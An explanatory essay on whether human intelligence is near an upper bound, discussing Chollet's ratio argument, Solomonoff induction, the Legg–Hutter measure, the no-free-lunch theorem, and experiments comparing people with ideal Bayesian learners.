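# Is human intelligence near its limit, and how far could machines surpass it?

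## What does it mean to say that human intelligence is near its limit?

Many people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to become far more intelligent than any person. They usually call such a machine a "superintelligence", meaning a system that exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* traces the concept back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some researchers and writers doubt that there is so much room above the human level. In their view, intelligence has a ceiling and capable people are already close to it, so a machine that reached the ceiling would be only a little more intelligent than those people.

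The AI researcher François Chollet made this case in a series of social media posts in March 2026, which the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in an essay that Asia Times reprinted. Chollet designed a well-known set of puzzles for testing how people and machines cope with unfamiliar problems. He objected to treating intelligence as a number that can rise forever, as in talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". An optimality bound is the best result any learner could reach on a given set of tasks with given data and resources.

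The quoted posts do not name the two quantities in the ratio. In a critical reply, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell takes Chollet to mean the conversion of experience into general models of the world. On this reading, intelligence is a matter of sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. This fits the formal definition in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which is built on the same idea.

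Chollet added a picture. People imagine that raising intelligence is like making a tower taller, where another storey can always go on top. He compared it to making a ball rounder. A lumpy ball gains a lot from the first hour of polishing, but once it is nearly spherical any further improvement is marginal. (Roundness has nothing to do with size, though. A marble can be as round as a planet, and a perfectly round ball leaves open how much thinking a mind gets through in a day.)

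He conceded that smart individuals "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet". He also granted that machines, without biological limits, will have advantages besides intelligence: faster processing, perfect recall and unlimited working memory. In people, working memory is limited to the few items a person can hold in mind and relate to one another at once. But he wrote that these advantages are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

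### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence has an upper bound.
2. Smart people are already near that bound.
3. People can obtain the machines' other advantages through external tools, such as notebooks, databases and computers.

Therefore the capability gap between people and machines, meaning the difference in what each can achieve at a task, will stay modest.

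Smith raises the possibility that superintelligent machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Chollet does not state this conclusion explicitly in the passages that Smith quotes.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, but it doesn't establish how close people are to the limit. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, so a best possible way to play exists, but we can't infer from this how close the world champion comes to it. The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, and especially on how near the limit people are. If people convert experience into understanding at 90 percent of the best possible rate, a perfect learner would get about 11 percent more out of the same experience, but it would get ten times as much if people manage only 10 percent of that rate. Chollet's "aren't quite" suggests something like the first case, but he gave no figure.

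Towell doubts that a single figure could measure how near people are to the bound. Evolution fitted human minds to the problems ancestral humans faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a short sequence of steps with a tool. People may well be close to the best possible learner on such problems. Towell argues that they are much further from it on problems where thousands of parts affect one another at once, as in protein folding. If that is right, how near they are to the bound depends on the mix of problems.

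Premise 3 depends on what counts as a tool. Chollet had already written in a 2017 essay, quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that human intelligence is "largely externalized". Smith takes the 2026 version to mean that groups of people with computing tools from before AI could approach AI's level in science, which is a bold claim that evidence could refute. El País' *¿El último invento del ser humano?* (2026) (roughly, "Humanity's last invention?") makes a looser claim, that machines would have to outperform people who use those same machines before anyone could call people unnecessary. If AI counts as a tool, premise 3 is much easier to defend but proves less, because a person who relies on a machine for most of the thinking may get excellent results even when the gap between the two, each working alone, is enormous.

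### Three claims that people run together

The claim that human intelligence is near its limit can mean at least three things. It can be about learning efficiency, meaning that people draw nearly all the conclusions their experience justifies. It can be about performance, meaning that people already do real tasks about as well as anyone or anything could. Or it can be about returns, meaning that a more able mind would achieve little extra, even where minds could be much more able.

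Suppose a doctor is learning to find tumours on a new kind of scan. She studies twenty labelled scans and draws every conclusion they can support, so no learner could do better from the same material. A machine that has studied a million scans will still find tumours that she misses, and each early discovery may save a life. The doctor has reached the limit of learning efficiency, but her performance is well short of the best possible, and greater ability would still bring large benefits.

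Suppose instead that the scans reveal only 80 percent of tumours, because the others leave no trace on the image. No one reading the scans can find more than that. The missing 20 percent is irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect predictor because the data do not determine the outcome. After thirty years of practice, the doctor finds 79 percent. Her performance is almost as good as the scans allow, but she was a slow learner if an ideal learner could have reached that level in a month. The last percentage point still matters, because it would mean finding 10,000 more tumours among a million patients who have them.

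In a third version, nobody can treat the disease. The doctor learns slowly and misses half of what a better reader would find, but replacing her with that reader would not lengthen anyone's life, so only the claim about returns is true.

The distinction matters because writers on this subject often confuse these claims. Smith presents Chollet's posts as a conjecture that intelligence has diminishing returns, which means that each further unit of ability adds less to the result than the one before. Chollet's ball analogy, however, is about how far ability can rise, and even a small rise could improve results a lot. Smith also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as supporters of the same hypothesis, but they claim that people's performance in many areas is already close to the irreducible error.

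Other sceptics argue only that greater intelligence would bring limited returns. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) takes the Manhattan Project as its example. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80 percent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. More genius at Los Alamos would not have produced more uranium. The *El País* essay makes a similar point about medicine, where a brilliant discovery cannot help patients until somebody runs the clinical trials, manufactures the drug and wins approval for it.

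These are serious points about how fast the world can change, but they don't support premise 2, because they would hold equally well if human intelligence were a thousandth of what is possible. The cost figures also need careful reading, because work that takes a small share of the budget can still contribute a lot. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

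### Smith's earlier conjecture

About a year before Chollet's posts, Smith made a narrower claim. He suggested that people may be extremely specialised in finding patterns in sparse data, combining those patterns into intuition and judgement, and communicating them in language. He thought they may have come close to the theoretical maximum in those areas. He did not extend this to mathematics, where he expected AI to overtake Terence Tao, whom he regards as the greatest living mathematician.

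Smith's evidence was the familiar impression that AI had improved quickly at mathematics, coding and forecasting over the previous year, while conversation with a chatbot did not seem much more intelligent than before. He says Tao gives a similar impression, sounding superhuman when he talks about mathematics but like a fairly smart, normal person when he talks about where to have lunch.

The observation fits the conjecture, but it also fits other explanations. Choosing a restaurant may leave so little room for improvement that most adults do it about as well as anyone could, in which case the observation would be weak evidence about the limits of judgement. People also rate a chatbot's judgement using their own, so they may not notice an improvement that goes beyond it. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where a proof settles whether a result is correct.

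Smith suggests that intelligence might top out because even an infinitely capable reasoner can extract only the information its data contain, and measurements of the world are always limited. In chaotic systems, a tiny error in measuring the present also grows into a huge error in predicting the future. These limits show that many tasks have a ceiling on performance, but they don't show that people have reached it, and they have no bearing on how efficiently people learn.

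### Quality, speed and scale

A reader who accepts premises 1 and 2 still has to ask which advantages they rule out. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing group or mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

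Each form corresponds to a kind of advantage that a machine can have in some degree, long before anyone would call it superintelligent:

- A **quality advantage** means drawing better conclusions from the same information and the same number of thinking steps.
- A **speed advantage** means doing the same thinking in less time.
- A **scale advantage** means running many copies, or holding far more information at once. This is a little broader than Bostrom's collective form, since a single machine that can take in a whole library has it too.

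A machine with only a hundredfold speed advantage over a good student would finish a three-hour exam in less than two minutes, with the same answers. A machine with a quality advantage would give better answers for the same amount of thought. One with a scale advantage could sit ten thousand exams in parallel, or answer each question with every textbook in view.

Speed and scale can matter a lot even if the quality of intelligence stays the same. The blog post *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a response to Chollet's essay of that year, argues through a thought experiment that scientific discovery would go faster if we simulated a larger population of average humans at a higher speed.

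Premises 1 and 2 limit only the quality advantage, so the rest of the argument depends on premise 3. Chollet's list of the machines' other strengths, as quoted, covers speed, working memory and recall but leaves out copying, which Smith puts first. A notebook helps its owner remember things, but it doesn't increase the number of human minds, which depends on falling birth rates. A company that wants more AI agents can build another data centre.

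Working memory is harder to classify. Towell considers it the weakest point in Chollet's case, because a notebook extends storage but doesn't increase how much a person can think about at once. Someone who writes down 500 variables can look up any of them, but can still relate only about seven at a time, by Towell's figure, and will miss a pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. By the definitions above, a machine that detects the pattern has a scale advantage, since it can consider more information at once, but from the outside this would look very much like better thinking.

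Smith comes to a similar view, although he takes Chollet's conjecture seriously. Some regularities in nature and society may be too diffuse for any person to grasp or put into words, but a machine that handles vast amounts of data could exploit them. A team of people would not overcome this limit, because its members have to simplify what they know before they can explain it to one another. If many such regularities exist, Smith writes, then Chollet is wrong, but whether they do is an open question.

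### Why forecasters care

The answer affects how far anyone can extend a trend. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* gives two examples of the kind of forecast Chollet rejects. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that steady gains in intelligence bring "super-exponential" value rather than diminishing returns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, compared OpenAI's successive models to students, from a preschooler (GPT-2) to a "smart high schooler" (GPT-4), and extrapolated from there. A participant in the online discussion *Do confident short timelines make sense?* made a similar comparison, but put GPT-2 at middle-school level and GPT-4 at undergraduate level. The two rankings place the same models several school years apart, so school levels are a poor measure of the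 models' intelligence.

That ladder supported an argument, which its own writer called naive, that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level, since the models had passed one human grade after another. If premises 1 and 2 are true, this would be no coincidence, because progress in quality would slow near the human level, where the ceiling is. On the other side, a commenter in the forum thread *why do people think humans are stupid* argues from evolution that people are about as stupid as a species can be and still build a civilisation, since slightly dimmer ancestors had millions of years to do it and never did. On that view, there is no reason to expect a ceiling nearby. Both arguments are indirect, and neither rests on a measurement of how well people think compared with how well anything could.

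Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs believe that AI systems will set off a "fast takeoff", in which capabilities rise rapidly, once they can improve their own successors, as Smith notes in his introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). If the limit on the quality of reasoning is low, each round of redesign would soon improve the systems' reasoning very little. They could still become faster, cheaper and more numerous, so a takeoff would be more like suddenly gaining a huge workforce than encountering a mind we couldn't understand.

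Those two outcomes call for different kinds of supervision. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, points out that people can mostly understand the games of AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. If intelligence is bounded in that way, human supervisors could check a machine's reasoning given enough time, and their main difficulty would be its volume. Towell fears the other outcome, in which people build systems they cannot steer because they cannot follow the reasoning, however much time they have.

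The question also matters for policy. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported from The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, on an emerging push to consider limits on how smart large language models (the systems behind chatbots) may become. The effect of such a limit would depend on the source of a machine's lead over humans. If premises 1 and 2 hold and premise 3 fails, any large lead would come from speed and scale, and a cap on the quality of a model's reasoning would not limit either.

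## Is there a best possible learner to measure people against?

Premise 1 is that intelligence has an upper bound, and for some problems the bound is easy to calculate. Suppose someone has to identify an item secretly picked from a list of 1,024, with every item equally likely, by asking yes/no questions. If each question splits the remaining items in half, ten questions are enough. A question that splits them unevenly will sometimes eliminate more than half, but it will eliminate less than half often enough that no strategy averages fewer than ten. Someone who needs 13 questions on average is therefore about 77 percent efficient (10 divided by 13), and even the most intelligent learner possible would need only three fewer.

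The bound limits how much anyone can learn from each answer, but not how fast they can think. A computer can't average fewer than ten questions either, but it can choose each one in microseconds. How much that helps depends on how quickly the answers arrive. If they arrive at once, the computer finishes before the person has thought of a second question. If each answer requires a week in a laboratory, the person takes 13 weeks and the computer takes ten, and nearly all of the difference comes from asking better questions.

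The figure of ten also depends on how likely each item is to be picked. Suppose the first player picks one favourite item half the time and chooses evenly among the others the rest of the time. An opponent who knows this asks about the favourite first and averages about six questions. An opponent who doesn't know it keeps halving the list and averages ten, even though he reasons perfectly well from what he has been told. He should notice the habit after enough games, but to work out how many that takes, we need to know how an ideal learner, one that draws every justified conclusion from its data, would treat patterns that nobody has told it about.

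### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of information in programs, proposed an answer in 1964. His learner sees a string of zeros and ones and has to predict the next one. It works like this:

1. List every program that could run on a universal computer, meaning a computer that can imitate any other.
2. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of ten bits gets 1/1,024, and a program of 11 bits gets 1/2,048.
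3. As the data come in, discard every program whose output disagrees with them.
4. Predict the next bit by adding up the weights of the surviving programs that print a 1 next, and dividing by the total weight of the survivors.

In symbols, the weight behind a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x,

and the predicted probability of a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. After 01010101, for example, the survivors include a short program that prints 01 forever and longer ones that print the same eight digits and then switch to something else. The short program carries far more weight, so the learner expects a 0. (Some survivors never print another digit, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to slightly less than one.)

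The method comes with a remarkable guarantee. Suppose some process with a computable description μ generates the data, possibly with an element of chance, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. At each step, take the gap between the learner's probability and the true one, and square it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these squares, over an unlimited number of predictions, is at most

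(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ).

If a 1,000-bit program describes the process, the total error never exceeds about 347. Because the total stays finite however many predictions the learner makes, the errors must approach zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The guarantee covers only what can be learned. When predicting a fair coin, the learner soon puts the chance of heads near one half but still guesses wrong half the time, because no learner can do better.

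A second guarantee compares the ideal learner with its rivals. In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg (2026) explains that a learner that pools many predictors can never do much worse than any one of them. The loss is one bit for an outcome to which the learner gave a probability of one half, two bits for one quarter, and so on. The learner's total loss exceeds a predictor's by at most −log w, where w is the weight the learner gave that predictor at the start. If a predictor started with a weight of 1/1,024, the learner's total loss will exceed its loss by at most ten bits, however many predictions they make. This is the same ten as in the guessing game, since the learner is in effect finding the right predictor among 1,024.

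So the best possible learner can be defined as a yardstick, but no one can build it. The third step requires knowing what every program will eventually print, and no general method can tell whether a silent program will print something or run forever. A cleverer design would not help, because the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg's version of the proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence against it. At each step, we run the predictor and write down whichever digit it considers less likely (either one, if it is undecided). The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gets any better at predicting it. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) cites a related result by Solomonoff, that any predictor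 with his error bound must be incomputable.

Defenders of the method reply that programs can approximate the ideal, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) reports. But anyone who uses an approximation has to stop refining it at some point and make a prediction. Sterkenburg notes that a computable rule for when to stop turns the approximation into an ordinary computable predictor, which has patterns it will never learn. If brains do nothing that a computer couldn't do in principle, people also have patterns they will never learn, and so will every machine. Therefore, no learner that could exist is the best over all computable patterns.

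The choice of universal computer causes a more practical difficulty. A pattern that takes a long program in one programming language may take a single command in another, which changes the pattern's starting weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough choice of computer can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. The starting weights matter little when there is a lot of data, but people often learn from a handful of examples, where the weights may determine almost everything the ideal learner predicts. The same person could therefore look nearly perfect compared with one version of the ideal learner and very poor compared with another.

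### Scoring action, and allowing for finite hardware

Predicting is only part of what we expect of an intelligent being, which also has to act. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, extended Solomonoff's idea to action in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine placing an agent π in every computable environment μ that pays out rewards, with the total reward in each environment scaled so that it never exceeds one. The agent's universal intelligence is

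Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all those environments,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ and K(μ) is again the length of the shortest program that describes it. The weights add up to no more than one, so the score can't exceed one either. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest possible score by combining Solomonoff's predictions with a search for the most rewarding plan.

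This is about as clean as a version of premise 1 could be, but we can learn little about people from it. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. The weights are a bigger problem. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. In any ordinary programming language, it would take an enormous program to describe a law court or a hospital, so an agent's performance there would barely affect its score.

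Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. Sterkenburg has a similar doubt about Solomonoff's learner. Its guarantees come from giving every candidate some weight, and it is not clear that favouring the simple ones adds anything.

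AIXI also has unlimited time and memory, which no brain or data centre will ever have. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a more realistic standard called bounded optimality. It starts from a particular machine, with its memory and speed, and a particular set of environments. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected score in those environments among all the programs the machine can run. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest score, and the machine could reach this bound by running it.

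This bound depends on the learner's hardware, though. The player who needs 13 questions can't hold 1,024 items in her head, and she has only a few seconds to think of each question. If no way of using her brain would lower her average, she is 100 percent efficient for her hardware but only 77 percent efficient in her use of the answers. A machine with more memory has a higher bound. So even if the brain makes superb use of its neurons, machines could still surpass us by a wide margin.

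### What does Chollet's ratio divide by what?

Chollet's 2019 definition equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency", whereas the Legg–Hutter measure counts total success. Slightly simplified, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the learner has to reach. Priors are the relevant knowledge the learner starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Chollet measures both priors and experience as fractions of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of that program the learner can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples, so it runs from zero to one. The full formula also averages over the courses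 of training a learner might go through, with no credit for those that fail.

Suppose the shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 relevant bits, so their priors are 0.2, and both face a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. One reaches the required skill after 300 bits of experience and scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The other absorbs information slowly and sees much of it several times, so it needs 800 bits and scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. By this measure, the first learner is twice as intelligent on this task.

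The formula alone has no maximum, because the fraction grows without limit as priors and experience shrink towards zero. It has one only if no learner can reliably reach a given skill without some minimum of information. In the guessing game, it is easy to prove that this minimum is ten bits. It is reasonable to expect a minimum for other well-defined tasks too, but Chollet's paper doesn't calculate any. Gurevich (2024) observes in *On a measure of intelligence* that Chollet's paper proves no theorems.

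Any ceiling would depend on which tasks are averaged. Chollet acknowledges this and gives an example. People shown a few points on a map can quickly find a nearly optimal shortest route through all of them. When asked for the longest route instead, they fall far short of the best possible and do worse than the very simple rule of going to the farthest remaining point each time. The two tasks look almost alike on paper, but Chollet suggests that the first resembles the navigation problems our brains evolved for.

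The ceiling also depends on prior knowledge. A child is born with expectations about objects, quantities, space and other people's goals, which evolved over a very long time. Chollet thinks measuring such knowledge is generally impractical, so he recommends comparing learners only when they start with similar knowledge and reach the same level of skill on the same tasks. He designed his ARC puzzles to allow such comparisons without calculating the formula.

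Chollet's formula, like Solomonoff's weights, depends on the choice of programming language. Gurevich considers a task whose generalisation difficulty is the ratio of two quantities, 1 and 100, or 1/100. He then switches to a language in which every program is a million bits longer. The ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, so a task rated as needing almost no generalisation is now rated close to the maximum of 1. Even if everyone agreed on a sensible language, the quantities would remain uncomputable. Gurevich concludes that Chollet uses the mathematics more as inspiration than as a foundation. It certainly won't provide I.Q.-style scores for how near people are to the bound.

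In 2019 Chollet saw "no *a priori* reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound". This is consistent with his 2026 posts, since he could have reached his present view from evidence, but it means premise 2 can't come from his definition. The definition also leaves out computing time and energy, which Chollet lists as possible additions, so a machine that learns from the same examples a thousand times faster scores no higher.

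### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

People on both sides of this debate appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s. David Wolpert proved the version for learning, and he and William Macready proved the version for search. The learning version concerns a finite set of inputs, each with an unknown label. All learners have the same expected error on inputs they have not seen, if we average over every possible labelling and weight each equally. The search version concerns finding the highest point of an unknown function. Any two methods that never check the same point twice perform identically on average over all functions from one finite set to another, again weighted equally.

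For example, a learner has opened seven of ten boxes, each of which contains either a coin or nothing. The other three could be filled in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely whatever the first seven contained, any guess about the three boxes will get 1.5 of them right on average. A genius would do no better than a coin toss, because we have assumed that the open boxes carry no information about the closed ones.

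The theorem does show that learning requires assumptions, and it rules out a learner that is best whatever the world is like. Solomonoff's learner avoids this result only by making an assumption about the world, namely that a computable process generates the data.

But as Chollet points out, the laws of physics make our world a specialised environment, very unlike the average that the theorem describes. In our world, what a learner has seen is usually evidence about what it hasn't. In the theorem's average, a person ties with a random guesser, and so would any superintelligence, so the theorem can't be used to measure how far apart they are on problems that actually occur. One learner may be better than another at everything that anybody will ever want done, and still tie with it on average by doing worse in worlds of pure noise.

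### The dispute over whether people are general

The theorem is part of a public argument that began in December 2025. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, had argued that human intelligence is not general. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "in fact extremely general" because, with enough time, memory and data, they can in principle learn anything computable. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

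LeCun and his colleagues answered at greater length two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue, as Towell does, that evolution made people specialists, and add that we don't notice because we can't see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers now play far better than he does, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards. They answer Hassabis's point about unlimited time and memory by saying that no one has either, and that with the resources people really have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

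Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. Hassabis means what a brain could learn with unlimited help, while Goldfeder and colleagues mean what it can learn in a lifetime, and both could be right. The "tiny sliver" point also applies to every machine. There are so many rules for assigning a yes or no to each string of 100 bits that specifying one takes about 10^30 bits in the worst case. No physical computer could store most of these rules, let alone learn them.

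Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that true generality is infeasible. They add that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has none left for any of them. This second point doesn't need the theorem, and it suggests that a specialist will usually beat a generalist *with the same resources*. A machine with a million times the resources of a human could be a mediocre generalist compared with similar machines and still outdo human specialists in their own fields.

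Carlsen's case is stronger evidence against a nearby limit, at least for performance. It shows that the best human performance in a field can be far below what is possible, and that people may not suspect this until a machine does better. It doesn't show that Carlsen learned inefficiently, because that depends on how much he learned from each game he played or studied. Chollet and his critics largely agree that human intelligence is specialised. He wrote in 2019 that the human intellect is unsuited to the large majority of conceivable tasks, so his claim that smart people are near the bound makes most sense as a claim about the tasks people evolved to handle, or similar ones.

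### Can one number measure intelligence at all?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to ranking minds on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. The possible goals and environments are very numerous, and a mind can be strong in some and weak in others. To get a single score, somebody has to sort the tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. If a Model X gives some system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

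Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six definitions, including IQ scores, learning efficiency and the ability to predict, and finds that no existing definition is widely accepted. A person could be near the limit by one definition and far from it by another.

This supports Towell's doubt that a single figure could measure how close people are to the bound, since the figure would depend on weights that somebody chose. The limit of ten questions in the guessing game still holds, because the task and the odds are fixed. Experiments that compare people with ideal learners also avoid the problem, by testing one well-defined task at a time.

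The objection also doesn't apply to every ranking. A machine that did better than people at every task would rank above them under any set of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a machine will exist soon, since they expect machines to keep an unfamiliar mixture of superhuman strengths and odd weaknesses. Even if one did, the size of its overall lead would still depend on the weights.

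## How close do people come to ideal learning in experiments?

Premise 2 is that smart people are already near the limit, so testing it requires evidence about people. Psychologists can get such evidence for small, well-defined tasks. They give people some information, calculate what an ideal learner would conclude from it, and measure how far people's answers fall short.

The calculation usually relies on Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose 1 percent of the cows in a region have a disease. A test detects 90 percent of infected cows, but it also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy ones. If a cow tests positive, the probability that it is infected is

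P(infected | positive) = (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083.

In a herd of 1,000, the test would pick out nine of the ten infected cows and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only nine of the 108 cows that test positive would have the disease. The 1 percent is the base rate, or prior probability. Someone who ignores it and answers 90 percent gives a figure about eleven times too high. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, and *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) lists it among dozens of systematic errors that experiments have revealed since the 1970s.

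People fall far short of ideal learning on puzzles like this. But these puzzles give people the numbers in writing, and people may handle evidence better when it comes from their own senses or years of experience.

### Combining sight and touch

The classic favourable result comes from a study of the senses. In 2002, Ernst and Banks asked people to judge the height of a bar by sight, by touch, or by both together (described in Rahnev and Denison, 2018, *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*). Participants saw a simulated bar, about 55 millimetres tall, through 3D glasses and felt it through motorised devices on the finger and thumb. Because the bar was simulated, the experimenters could make the picture less reliable by adding visual noise.

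The ideal way to combine two noisy measurements is to take a weighted average. If σ² is the variance of a measurement (a measure of how much it scatters), the ideal weight for sight is

weight of sight = (1/σ² for sight) ÷ (1/σ² for sight + 1/σ² for touch),

and touch gets the rest. The experimenters first measured each sense alone. By touch, people could tell two bars apart fairly reliably when their heights differed by about 8.5 percent, or nearly 5 millimetres. By sight, they needed a difference of about 4 percent with a clear picture and 20 percent with the noisiest one. An ideal observer with those senses would give sight about 82 percent of the weight when the picture is clear and only about 15 percent when it is noisiest.

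The experimenters then made the visible bar up to 6 millimetres taller or shorter than the one people felt. Nobody noticed the conflict, but the experimenters could work out from people's judgements how much weight they gave each sense. The weights changed with the noise much as the formula predicts, and judgements using both senses were more precise than those using either alone, again by about the predicted amount. People did this within one second and without feedback. The study had only four participants, but Rahnev and Denison report that many later studies found similar results with other pairs of senses.

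However, the ideal observer in this experiment is limited to the information that human eyes and fingers provide. The result means that people waste little of this information, but even a cheap pair of callipers would measure the bar far more precisely than they can. The experiment also doesn't measure how quickly people learned to combine their senses. According to Rahnev and Denison, children don't do this optimally until they are about ten years old.

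### Predicting lifespans and film takings

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people reason as well about everyday matters. They gave short questionnaires to two groups of undergraduates, of 208 and 142. A typical question was how much a film would take in total if it had taken $10 million so far. Others were how long a man of a given age would live, and how long a cake would stay in the oven if it had already been baking for 35 minutes.

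The ideal answer combines two things: how common each possible total is in the world, and how likely we would be to come across the film, man or cake at this particular point. If every point is equally likely, then

P(total | amount so far) is proportional to P(total) ÷ total,

for every total at least as large as the amount so far. The best guess is the median, which the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

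This formula leads to very different predictions for different quantities. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, so the ideal prediction for a film's total is about 50 percent more than it has earned so far. A film that has earned $6 million should reach about $9 million, and one that has earned $40 million should reach about $60 million. Men's lifespans cluster around 75, so the ideal prediction stays near 75 for a young or middle-aged man and is slightly above his present age for an old man. Adding 50 percent would be absurd for lifespans, since it would predict that a 75-year-old man will live to 112.

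The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal predictions for lifespans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and the terms of US House members. They were also close for cake baking times. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the real distributions from public records, including the takings of 5,302 films, so they could not adjust the predictions afterwards to fit the answers better. They concluded that people use prior probabilities in everyday judgements, contrary to what experiments on base-rate neglect suggest.

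The students did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. An ideal predictor who knows the records would add about six and a half years to however long a pharaoh has already ruled, and the students' predictions were too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a typical reign lasted, and the median answer was 30 years, which is far too long. A predictor who believed that would add about twelve years, close to what the first group added, so the first group seems to have reasoned roughly correctly from a false belief about how long pharaohs ruled.

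Drawing the right conclusion from what you already know is only part of learning. Chollet's ratio is about sample efficiency. The students had about twenty years of experience with subjects such as films, cakes and old age, and the study didn't measure how much of it they had needed.

### Smart individuals or smart crowds?

The near-ideal answers also came from groups rather than individuals. Each student made only one prediction about each kind of quantity, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the median of a few dozen predictions with the ideal. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, conjectured that the answers were accurate mainly because they were pooled. They replaced the full Bayesian calculation with simple rules of thumb that an individual might follow.

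An extreme case shows how pooling answers could work. Suppose a questionnaire asks students to predict the lifespan of an 18-year-old man, and each student just thinks of one man who has died and writes down his age at death. Lifespans in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's data average about 75 years with a standard deviation of 16, so the students' median answer would be about 75, close to the ideal prediction. Half the students would still miss that figure by more than ten years, but their errors wouldn't show in the median because they go in both directions.

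This matters for premise 2 because Chollet's claim is about smart individuals. If Mozer, Pashler and Homaei are right, the study tells us that a crowd can be close to ideal when most of its members are not. (A crowd that does so well is good news for premise 3, which allows people to use all the help they can get.)

To test individuals, a researcher has to give each person many trials. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Each person made 480 judgements on each of four days. In such experiments the group usually shows little preference for either answer, but in 57 of these 68 sessions the individual favoured one answer more than chance could explain. People also tended to keep the same bias from one day to the next.

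However, these biases may have lowered accuracy only slightly. Over 480 trials, giving one answer 55 percent of the time is a statistically significant bias, but it barely reduces the number of correct judgements. So the reanalysis shows that most individuals depart from the ideal, but not that they are far from it.

### Learning from a single example

None of these experiments measures how people learn something new, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 different characters. People were wrong about 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for random guessing.

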